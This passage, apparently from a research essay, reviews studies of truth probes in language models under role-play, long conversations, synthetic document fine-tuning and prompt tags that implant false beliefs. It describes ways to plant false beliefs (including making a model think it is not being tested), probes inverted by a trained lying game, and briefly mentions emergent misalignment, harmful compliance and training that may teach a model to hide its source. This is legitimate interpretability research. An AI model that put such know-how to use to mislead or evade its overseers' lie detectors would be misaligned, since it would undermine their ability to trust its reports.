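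Use is the hardest condition to test, because a liar can use true beliefs to deceive, just as an honest speaker can use them to inform. Fiction creates a similar difficulty. A model that continues a SpongeBob story should put Bikini Bottom in the Pacific whatever it represents about real geography, so the continuation is weak evidence of what the model represents as real. An experimenter could instead move the activations along the truth direction and compare the effects on factual answers and on the story. If the factual answers changed but the locations in the story did not, that would be good evidence that the direction concerns the real world in particular.

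## When the model speaks as someone else

In the texts about Anna, a narrator states what is real and describes her mistake. But a user can ask a language model to answer as Anna, or as Aristotle. The model then states that speaker's false belief in the first person, and nothing in the text corrects it. A truth probe might still track what is true in the real world, or it might start to track what the speaker believes.

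### Writers, characters and the Assistant

Training text comes from many writers who disagree with one another. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes infer what the writer of a passage believes and wants, and use this to predict what comes next. He illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe one set of claims, others believe a different set, and a third group believes both, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten claims by a single unnamed writer.

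Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it generated that author's claims 89% of the time. The network has no beliefs of its own about the disputed claims. Andreas thinks the same is true of any language model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs, and that the only beliefs in such a model are those of the people it is modelling at the moment.

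The encyclopedia may make this look more natural than it is for real text, because its two camps are equally common and neither is right. Nearly all real writers agree that Paris is in France, so a model would presumably do better to store that fact once and treat a writer who denies it as an exception.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. On their account the underlying model has no beliefs, although the character can have them. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. They would describe the model as playing an honest, knowledgeable person speaking in 2018.

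The model also doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have picked an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object twice, it may name two different ones, each consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, a conversation narrows down which characters the model could be playing, and a later turn can change which one it plays. Shanahan and colleagues developed this account for models trained only to predict text, and say it is unclear how well it applies after further training.

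In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to models with that further training. In their view, learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users normally talk to. They compare the model to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have written the mistake on purpose or may not know better. This distinction makes sense only if the author's knowledge is separate from the character's.

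These accounts suggest different results that an experiment could tell apart. If beliefs belong only to speakers, a truth probe should track what the current speaker believes. If the model is more like an author, its activations should still represent the real answer while a character denies it. None of the accounts is precise enough for either result to refute it.

### A conversation that inverts a probe

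In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a truth probe behaves as a conversation goes on, mostly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply. They recorded the activations at that word and trained a probe on general questions to separate factual answers from false ones.

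Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the false one. The factuality margin for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

A positive margin means that factual answers generally score higher, and a negative margin means that the false ones do.

The first test was a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model then answers two questions incorrectly, for example by placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After this script, the margin on other general questions turned negative. The probe had evidently tracked something closer to "the right answer to give here" than to "true". Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to separate true from false in both. Their main results use this more robust probe.

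They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced, as though Gemma had taken part in them. One is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct before and after each conversation.

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
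|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The probe showed the same pattern. The margin on general questions stayed positive and changed little, while the margin on each conversation's own topic turned negative. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying one.

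The results on general questions are stable partly because the researchers chose which layer to read based in part on how well the probe did on general questions in these same conversations. They did not select for the inversion, which appeared in most layers from about a third of the way through the network. The consciousness questions are also an awkward test, because the researchers had to count "no" as the factual answer to whether the model has conscious experiences. The chakras conversation has less of this problem.

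The inversion can come and go. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin switched between positive and negative depending on which part Gemma was playing. In another test, the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin recovered much of its drop but stayed below zero. Lampinen and colleagues take such quick reversals as a sign that the model is playing a role and has not changed its underlying knowledge.

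Openly fictional text had much less effect. After the model told a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about that topic barely moved. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name as the one under test becomes conscious. These stories also put false content in the model's own turn, so that alone is not enough to invert the probe. One difference is that the story is over when the question is asked, while the role-play is still going on. Asking the question halfway through the story would be a fairer comparison.

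These results don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, because the probe is applied to activations after the answer is already in place. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tried steering with a different direction, taken from the word just before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be "yes". Pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma say "yes" more often to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation. An experimenter who tested only those questions would have wrongly concluded that the push works the same way throughout a conversation.

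The effect may depend on model size. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

### Darwin and the aether

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about role-play. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the person would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, the first group includes the claim that light travels through a substance called the aether. Because all the claims are false, a difference in results between the two groups cannot be due to whether the claims are true.

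They compared five ways of changing who the model speaks as:

1. A prompt describes the person, the period and the limits of the person's knowledge.
2. The prompt instead contains up to 32 biographical questions and answers, which never say who the person is.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model on 300 answers in character.
4. Open Character Training starts from a short description of the character's voice and outlook, trains the model to prefer replies in character to its usual ones, and then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.
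5. Emergent misalignment involves no historical figure. It happens when narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations as well.

When asked about its name, birthplace and so on, the model answered as the historical person every time with the descriptive prompt, 98% of the time after fine-tuning, and 50% of the time with 32 biographical answers.

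The researchers trained probes on the model's internal representations of true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. They scaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They call the distance that false claims moved towards 1 the lift. They also tested the model's behaviour by having it assert a false claim and then challenging it, or by asking it a question whose answer depends on the claim.

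| Training | Lift | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting and ordinary persona fine-tuning change the model's outputs but hardly change what it represents as true. Character training changes the representation more, and emergent misalignment changes it most.

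The persona selection account could explain that order. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on bad medical advice makes a model more like a character who would give such advice. That would change the Assistant itself, whereas a prompt to speak as Darwin could leave the Assistant unchanged and give it a role to play. But the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, so whatever changed in the model usually didn't show in its answers.

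The three lifts measure slightly different things. The +0.05 is the change in probe score for claims the person would have believed. The +0.124 is the change for such claims minus the change for claims the person would have rejected, measured at layer 30 of the model's 80 layers. At layer 56 that difference is +0.201. The +0.28, also from layer 56, is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. The 56% next to it covers 13 kinds of false statement, including harmless geography errors, for which the probe scores hardly moved. The misaligned model stood by false claims of every kind at high rates, so some of the 56% probably reflects a general tendency to stand by whatever it has said.

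### What the persona protects

The claims that Darwin would have believed did not move far, but they moved differently from the others. With the descriptive prompt, probe scores at layer 30 fell for every kind of statement the researchers tested. The raw score fell by 2.38 units for simple truths, 1.88 for false claims that the person would have rejected, and only 0.91 for false claims that the person would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between the last two a protection gap.

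At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 for the descriptive prompt, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for the biographical answers. These numbers are also in raw units, so they can't be compared with the lifts. The gap was positive for all 15 personas with both the descriptive prompt and persona fine-tuning.

The model's behaviour was selective in the same way. After persona fine-tuning, it stood by 14% of the false claims the person would have believed but only 0.5% of those the person would have rejected. It stood by 65% of the true statements the person would have accepted. After character training, it stood by 62% of the false claims the person would have believed and 13.5% of those the person would have rejected.

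The protection is less specific to the persona than this suggests. When the researchers replaced each person's biographical answers with a random mixture from the other 14 people, the gap at layer 30 of Llama was still 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the right person. With neutral facts about things like Antarctica, it was 0.33. So most of the effect doesn't require the right biography, and some of it requires no biography at all. But in the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

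### Why one probe inverts and the other hardly moves

A conversation of a few turns reversed the probe's output in Gemma, while training Llama to speak as Darwin moved its probe's output by a twentieth of the distance between false and true. The difference between the models may explain this, but the experiments also used different questions, put the statement in different places and trained the probe differently.

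Lampinen and colleagues asked about claims already made in the conversation, whereas the Darwin prompt never mentions the aether, so the model has to infer his view of it from who he was. Some of the questions in the consciousness conversation are also about "you". If Gemma is playing a conscious machine, "yes" is the correct answer about the character, just as "blue" is the correct answer about Anna's belief. This doesn't explain the chakras result unless those questions were also about the speaker. Repetition alone doesn't explain it either, since the story about the sun also repeated its false content and had little effect. A direct test would be to discuss the aether for several turns with the model playing Darwin and then apply the probe.

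The position of the claim also differs. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in the user's turn, and a model playing Darwin doesn't have to treat what a user says as Darwin's opinion. They report that placing the claims in the model's turn instead did not significantly change their results.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected false answers that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B gave when playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter, and true answers that the same models gave as a normal assistant. They then inserted both kinds of answer as the model's reply to the same prompt, which tells the model to play the character. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting whether the model is in a role.

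Von Klinski and colleagues measured success by the chance that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 0 means a complete reversal. Their own probe scored 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.9 on Gemma. A model can therefore state a persona's false claims in its own turn, on exactly the topics where the persona is wrong, without inverting every probe. These tests used single questions, and the researchers name longer conversations as the next thing to test.

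### What the probe learned to separate

How the probe was trained made a large difference. The table compares three of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Llama. The last column comes from a separate test in which the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, if the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the true answer is (13) and the false answer is [11].

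| Probe trained on | True and false answers in character | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false sentences | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same sentences as the model's replies | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes scored the obedient false answer above the disobedient true one almost every time. In ordinary training data, true answers are also obedient, so a probe trained on that data could learn to detect either property. When the prompt tells the model to be a flat-earther, the obedient answer is false.

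Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe much like the first one in the table. They tested whether it could separate ordinary true and false statements in a chat format. It scored 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama but did no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30. This is a reason to trust their layer 56 results more than their layer 30 results, which include the +0.124 for character training and the comparison with other people's biographies.

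The statement's position and the probe's training may also interact. A probe that partly detects obedience has much more to detect when the false claim is the model's own reply than when a user makes it. That would help explain why the probe's output in Llama did not change, even if the probe was not measuring only truth.

It would not explain why the probe in Gemma inverted. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day questions in its training data, which serve much the same purpose as questions where the prompt requires a wrong answer. But opposite day is a game, and a speaker who says the earth is larger than the sun still believes the sun is larger. In that training data, the true answer is always the one the speaker sincerely believes. The chakras conversation may be the first place where the true answer differs from the speaker's belief, so the probe could have been tracking that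 belief all along.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) works out this kind of ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the secret and a rival the opposite value. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases cannot distinguish them. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's score for detecting one is 1 minus its score for detecting the other.

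Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies alone scored 0.006 at detecting the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret is in the prompt, so the second probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Still, the result shows that a probe can invert almost completely while the true value remains easy to decode. So an inverted margin in the chakras conversation is not evidence that Gemma no longer represents the real answer.

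There may also be more than one truth direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Ying and colleagues that truth directions range from very general to specific to one subject. A direction learned from basic science questions might then classify claims about chakras poorly, even though it worked on them before the conversation. Applying the probe from von Klinski and colleagues to the chakras conversation would help distinguish these explanations, because that probe passed a test in which a character privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13.

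Jayabahu also warns that, when comparing kinds of training, fitting a new probe for each condition can create differences that a single probe doesn't show. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 and an older one scored 0.986 on the same cases. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted new probes for each of their fine-tuned models, but they also tried the original probe. With the original probe, the effect of emergent misalignment rose from +0.29 to +0.48 for statements that deny atrocities. The effect of character training at layer 56 fell from +0.201 to +0.04, then rose to +0.39 when they kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points for the trained model. The effect of character training was positive each time, but its size depended heavily on which probe they used and how they set its scale.

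### A different world or a different emphasis

The two studies also use the probe to measure different things. In one, a negative margin means that "yes" and "no" have swapped places for the same questions. Sturgeon and colleagues compared false claims with each other, never a claim with its own denial, so their protection gap can grow even if no false claim scores above a true one. After persona fine-tuning, false claims that the person would have believed scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true, while true claims that the person would also have accepted scored 0.86. The persona made some false claims look less false than others, which is better described as a shift in emphasis than as a switch to the person's view of what is true.

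If the model had adopted Darwin's view of the world, it should also have given lower scores to truths he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with statements that are true today but were not accepted by people of the period, such as the germ theory of disease for someone who lived before the 1850s. Neither prompting nor persona fine-tuning lowered the scores of these statements significantly more than the scores of truths the period did accept. In terms of the Anna example, the model has slightly raised the value "blue" without lowering "red".

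Gemma's reversal was complete for the topic of the conversation, but it did not extend to general facts, and one change of speaker could undo it. This would fit if the speaker's view were one more frame, like Anna's belief, and the probe read the value for whichever frame is active. Steele and colleagues found that a small router selects the frame in their short texts, but nobody has looked for one in these conversations. The same pattern would appear if the model stored nothing about the speaker's view and recomputed it from the earlier turns.

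Character training comes closest to changing whose world the model represents. In Llama, it lowered the scores of truths that the period rejected by 0.146 more than the scores of truths that the period accepted, and it made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. The drop in scores appeared only with the newly fitted probe, not the original one, so the denials are stronger evidence. But a model that is playing its part well would also produce those denials.

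## False documents in training and in the prompt

Training a model to answer as Darwin gives it a character to play, which may not change what the model itself represents as true. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), researchers instead generate thousands of documents that treat a false claim as common knowledge, then train the model on them without assigning it a character. They use SDF in safety tests, where they may want a model to believe that nobody is testing it. The model might come to represent the false claim as true of the real world, or it might learn the claim as part of a fictional universe and leave its representation of the real world unchanged.

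### A world where cakes bake at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. According to one of them, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). The method has four steps:

1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
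2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then comes up with specific documents of each kind and writes them.
3. The language model critiques and revises each document. This helps mainly by making the documents more consistent with the universe and more direct about the claim. Realism matters much less.
4. The researchers put a fixed tag at the start of each of 40,000 documents, mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the model to predict all the text except the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to mention the claim when answering unrelated questions.

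Variety in the documents had little effect on whether the model repeated a claim when asked directly, but it strongly affected whether the model used the claim elsewhere. Variety can be hard to achieve. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that their synthetic documents once contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times.

### Testing how deep the belief goes

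Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model applies a claim beyond direct questions by giving it tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it. For the claim about cake, they asked for smart oven code, safety advice for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on the claim because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The fine-tuned models usually followed the false claim, except when it was very implausible. The original model did the same when its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, argued for the claim.

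The researchers challenged the prompted and fine-tuned models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed, asked it to find the errors in a passage supporting the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept it and sometimes defended it with details from the invented universe. Giving the fine-tuned models more time to reason didn't correct them either. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F.

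A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims in the prompt, which the model abandoned under pressure. A reversal in the probe's classifications is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change in the model, as it was in the conversation about chakras.

The researchers also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then trained "adversarial" probes to separate true claims from false ones on all subjects but one, and tested them on the one left out. The implanted true claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents.

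| Kind of claim | Example | Survives challenges | Adversarial probes identify it as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | usually | no |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | usually | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually | yes |
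| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | less often | yes |

A model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe identifies as false. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals. But the probe also relied on features that respond to how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

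The claim about gravity is the clearest case of a model with two conflicting accounts. The fine-tuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to critique a passage that stated it. The wording of the request seems to have determined which account the model used.

### Warnings and pretence

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labelling training documents as false would help keep models from believing them, since a model might then learn that the documents describe a fictional universe. They began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also specified which parts were false, and another attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". When asked, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. But training on them implanted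 the more plausible claims about as well as training without the warnings, and the warnings reduced belief only in the egregious claims.

A human reader would probably keep everything below such a warning separate from their beliefs about the real world. Training does little to make a model do this, because learning that cakes bake at 450°F helps it predict the document whether or not the claim is true.

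An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. In this version, the researchers trained the model on chats instead of documents, with a system prompt that described the false universe, stated that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer treated any of the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays roles but not its usual truthful character.

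A simpler possibility is that the model produced the right replies by reading the system prompt, which described the false universe, without storing the claims. The longer warning also summarised the false universe but didn't prevent the belief, which counts against this explanation. But the warning was attached to documents, where even an instruction to pretend was less effective than in chats. A cleaner test would keep the chats and the description of the universe but remove the instruction to pretend.

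### Questions that could tell the two apart

Suppose a model has learned from synthetic documents that cakes bake at 450°F. The table shows the answers to expect if the model now represents this as true in the real world, and if it represents this as true only in a fictional one.

| Question | Changed account of reality | Added fictional universe |
|---|---|---|
| What temperature should I bake a cake at? | 450°F | 450°F if the model uses the fictional universe by default, otherwise 350°F |
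| Write a program that preheats a smart oven for a cake. | 450°F | the same as for the direct question |
| In reality, what temperature do bakers use? | 450°F | 350°F |
| According to the documents about high-temperature baking, what do they use? | 450°F | 450°F |
| In a new story set in an ordinary kitchen, what temperature does the baker choose? | 450°F | 350°F |

The direct question and the programming task can't show whether the model treats the claim as true in reality, because it may answer from the fictional universe by default. The question about the documents checks that the model has learned the claim. Without that check, an answer of 350°F to the "in reality" question might only mean that the training failed. The story is useful because it should inherit the real temperature by Fauconnier's default.

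A model can also fail the programming task without regarding the claim as fictional. Højmark and Scheurer found that their models could often recall a claim when asked but didn't use it in later tasks. They think this happened because the claim didn't come up in the models' reasoning. To make it come up more often, they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages.

The "in reality" question also has a weakness, because the synthetic documents present the claim as established fact and the answer is therefore 450°F in their world too. The instruction to disregard false training is a better test because it refers to the documents from outside. Most of the plausible claims persisted under that instruction, which favours the view that training changed the model's account of reality for those claims.

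### Could the model be playing a role?

A model might also act out a claim without being told to. Lucassen (2025), in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, showed how easily an experimenter could mistake acting for belief. When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to believe a false claim about honey, the model scored 100% on all four main measures from earlier work on SDF. It still scored about 100% when Lucassen added two of that work's stress tests.

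Slocum and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own tests. The model they prompted to pretend also did well on direct questions, but it did poorly when told to scrutinise its beliefs, whereas the fine-tuned model still did well. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model wasn't just pretending as the prompted model was. It could still have been playing a role that it kept up even when told to answer sincerely.

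Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a researcher who uses SDF still has to establish what the fine-tuned model believes, using much the same methods as for any other model. They expect a belief's stability across contexts to depend mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. For example, when they told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

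The results from SDF partly support this view. The more probable a false claim was under the original model, the better the training worked. But the claim's source also mattered, since the model maintained claims implanted by training under challenges that made it abandon the same claims given in a prompt.

Lucassen proposed testing whether a model acts on a false belief even when doing so conflicts with another of its goals, such as avoiding harm. The test claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the questions came from users who clearly planned to drink it undiluted. Lucassen expected only the fine-tuned model to go along with this, but the results did not fit this prediction. A commenter pointed out that the model had learned the claim poorly, perhaps because some of the documents contradicted it. Harmful behaviour also does not prove sincere belief, since Lucassen later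 found that another model, R1, complied with harmful requests even when the prompt marked the scenario as fictional and R1 acknowledged this in its reasoning.

### Facts in a tag

SDF requires a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that believes any claim placed inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, placing each document's claim in the tag before it. They included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also trained it on the original model's answers to ordinary requests where the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. They then tested the model on claims that were not in the training data.

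A response counted as belief only if it acted on the claim and neither the response nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the original model's responses met this standard 9% of the time. In training runs that varied the number of claims, the rate rose to 65% with 100 claims and 86% with 10,000.

This measure is how often a model accepts a claim without attributing it to the prompt. A model that writes "the provided facts state" is treating the claim as true only according to the prompt. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the claims in about 90% of cases, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

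Sutradhar and Roger compared their method with 25 models that had each learned one claim through ordinary SDF. The model with the tag came close to those models when reasoning about a claim's consequences or making rough estimates, except about events after its training data ended. In practical tasks, it mentioned the prompt much more often. Further training that rewarded it for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt narrowed the gap, but the researchers warn that this may only have taught the model to hide its source.

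The model trained with the tag also maintained the claim less often than the single-claim SDF models when a user challenged it. In one test, the user asks whether the claim is accurate, then objects twice that reliable sources contradict it. The original model maintained the claim in 0.6% of conversations, the model trained with the tag in 47%, and the version with further training in 55%, still below the single-claim SDF models. These figures don't show how often a model abandoned the claim, because a conversation also counts as a failure if the model never accepted it.

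The experiment doesn't establish why the others abandoned the false claims, but the weakest cases suggest two reasons. When a claim was egregious, the model had learned strong contrary information in training. When a claim was about events after the training data ends, only the prompt supported it, and the model tended to attribute it to the prompt. A model trained on thousands of documents has many details it can use to defend a claim, and its prompt contains no source to discount.

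Sutradhar and Roger also examined the models' activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten at each layer. For false statements in the system prompt, the original model averaged 1.74 such words without the tag and 1.46 with it. The trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34 without the tag and at most 0.01 with it. The tag therefore seems to work somewhat like "in the painting", as a sign that what follows holds in this context. But the count also dropped without the tag, which means the training made the models less likely to register false statements as false in general.

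To compare how the two methods affect what a model treats as real, the researchers also asked whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things less than a 1% chance of being real. This rose to 12% in the model trained with the tag and 34% in the single-claim SDF models, although all of them still recognised famous fiction such as Hogwarts. If the SDF models had treated their training documents as fiction, there would be little reason to expect orrenite to seem more real to them. The result is therefore evidence that SDF changed what the models represent as real, but it concerns how readily they accept unfamiliar names, not whether they believe the implanted claim.

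## Details the text never states

The synthetic documents about cakes repeat the oven temperature thousands of times, but they leave out nearly everything else about the kitchens they describe. Ordinary text does the same. Consider one sentence:

> Ben filled his red cup with coffee and drank half of it.

A detail of this scene can be stated, implied, filled in by default, or left open. The easiest way to tell which is to imagine a later sentence about it.

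| Condition | Detail | Effect of a later sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The cup is red. | "The cup was blue" contradicts the text. |
| Implied | The cup can hold liquid. | "The cup had no bottom" contradicts it too. |
| Filled in by default | The coffee is hot. | "The coffee was cold, as he liked it" corrects the reader but contradicts nothing. |
| Open | Where Ben got the cup | "It was a present from his sister" just adds a fact. |

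The text mentions neither the coffee's temperature nor where the cup came from, but most readers have assumed something about the temperature.

### Truth in fiction

Philosophers have studied these gaps mainly in novels, where there is no real cup to check. The best-known account is Lewis's *Truth in Fiction* (1978). Lewis considers the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and counts a claim as true in the fiction if it holds in the ones most like ours. A second version compares these worlds instead with the world as the story's original community believed it to be, so the world of "Little Red Riding Hood" has no computers.

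Readers imagine a fictional world to be as much like the real one as the text allows. Ryan calls this the principle of minimal departure in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*. Readers assume Charles Bovary has two legs, because most people do and Flaubert would have mentioned a missing one. The principle also applies to fantasy. When Kafka turns Gregor Samsa into an insect, readers assume he has six legs and can climb walls.

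Other stories also supply defaults. In his *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis imagines a tale about a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire even if the tale hardly mentions it, because dragons in other tales do. A language model presumably learns this kind of default the same way it learns that people have two legs, since both are regularities in text.

One objection is that minimal departure brings too much into a fiction. Flaubert's novel never mentions Bordeaux, but the principle puts Bordeaux and every other real town in Emma Bovary's France. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog argues that only relevant facts enter a fiction, because most of the others would be distracting. Ryan replies that the principle mainly rules out bad inferences, such as an interpretation that depends on Charles having one leg. It leaves many other details open. If an author never mentions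 a character's eye colour, a world where her eyes are blue is as close to ours as one where they are brown.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such a detail is settled. Roman Ingarden, a Polish philosopher, argued in 1931 that literary works contain places of indeterminacy, where the object described is neither one way nor the other. Nicholas Wolterstorff took a similar view of how many children Lady Macbeth had, writing that "there is no such thing to know". Ryan accepts this for someone who thinks of Lady Macbeth as Shakespeare's creation, but she argues that a reader absorbed in the play imagines a woman with a definite number of children that the play doesn't reveal.

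Blumberg and Holguín (2023), in *Fictional Reality*, go further and claim there is a fact about whether Sherlock Holmes had an odd or an even number of hairs when he met Watson, although nobody could find out. Lewis had called this kind of view absurd. But the standard analysis makes it hard to explain why anyone would wonder whether the number was odd or even. On that analysis, a claim is true in a fiction only if it holds in every world compatible with what the fiction settles. Neither "odd" nor "even" does, so a well-informed reader could know that neither is true in the fiction.

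This dispute matters less for a model that predicts text. Conan Doyle could have gone on to write either "odd" or "even", whether or not there was already a fact about it. To predict his next word well, a model needs accurate probabilities for both, and none of these accounts provides them.

### A sum over situations

Let t be the text so far, w a possible next word, and s a fully specified situation. Probability theory then gives

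P(w | t) = Σₛ P(s | t) · P(w | t, s)

The first factor is the probability of the situation given the text. The second is the probability that the writer continues with w if the writer is describing that situation. A situation the text rules out has zero weight. The formula describes the output of a perfect predictor, and a network could produce the same output without representing any situations.

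Suppose a story mentions a cup on a shelf next to a toy fire engine, and the cup can only be white, blue, red or yellow. The second column of the table gives a made-up probability for each colour. The next sentence is "It matched the fire engine." Suppose also that 90% of toy fire engines are red, 8% yellow and 2% white, and that a writer is equally likely to mention a match whatever the colour. The updated probability of each colour is its original probability multiplied by the share of fire engines in that colour, divided by the sum of these products for all four colours.

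| Colour of the cup | Before the sentence | Share of fire engines | Product | After the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.90 |
| Yellow | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 |

Suppose the story continues "The cup was", and writers name the colour next 30% of the time. The probability of "red" is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 with the fire engine sentence and would be 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 without it. If writers choose "empty" 10% of the time whatever the cup's colour, the probability of "empty" is 0.10 in both cases.

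But a writer who has just compared the cup to a fire engine has little reason to add that it was red. If the comparison lowers the chance of naming the colour to 5%, the probability of "red" becomes 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. That is lower than the 0.06 without the comparison, even though the cup is now far more likely to be red. Because the probability of a word depends on what people bother to write as well as on the situation, an experimenter can't infer the situation directly from that probability.

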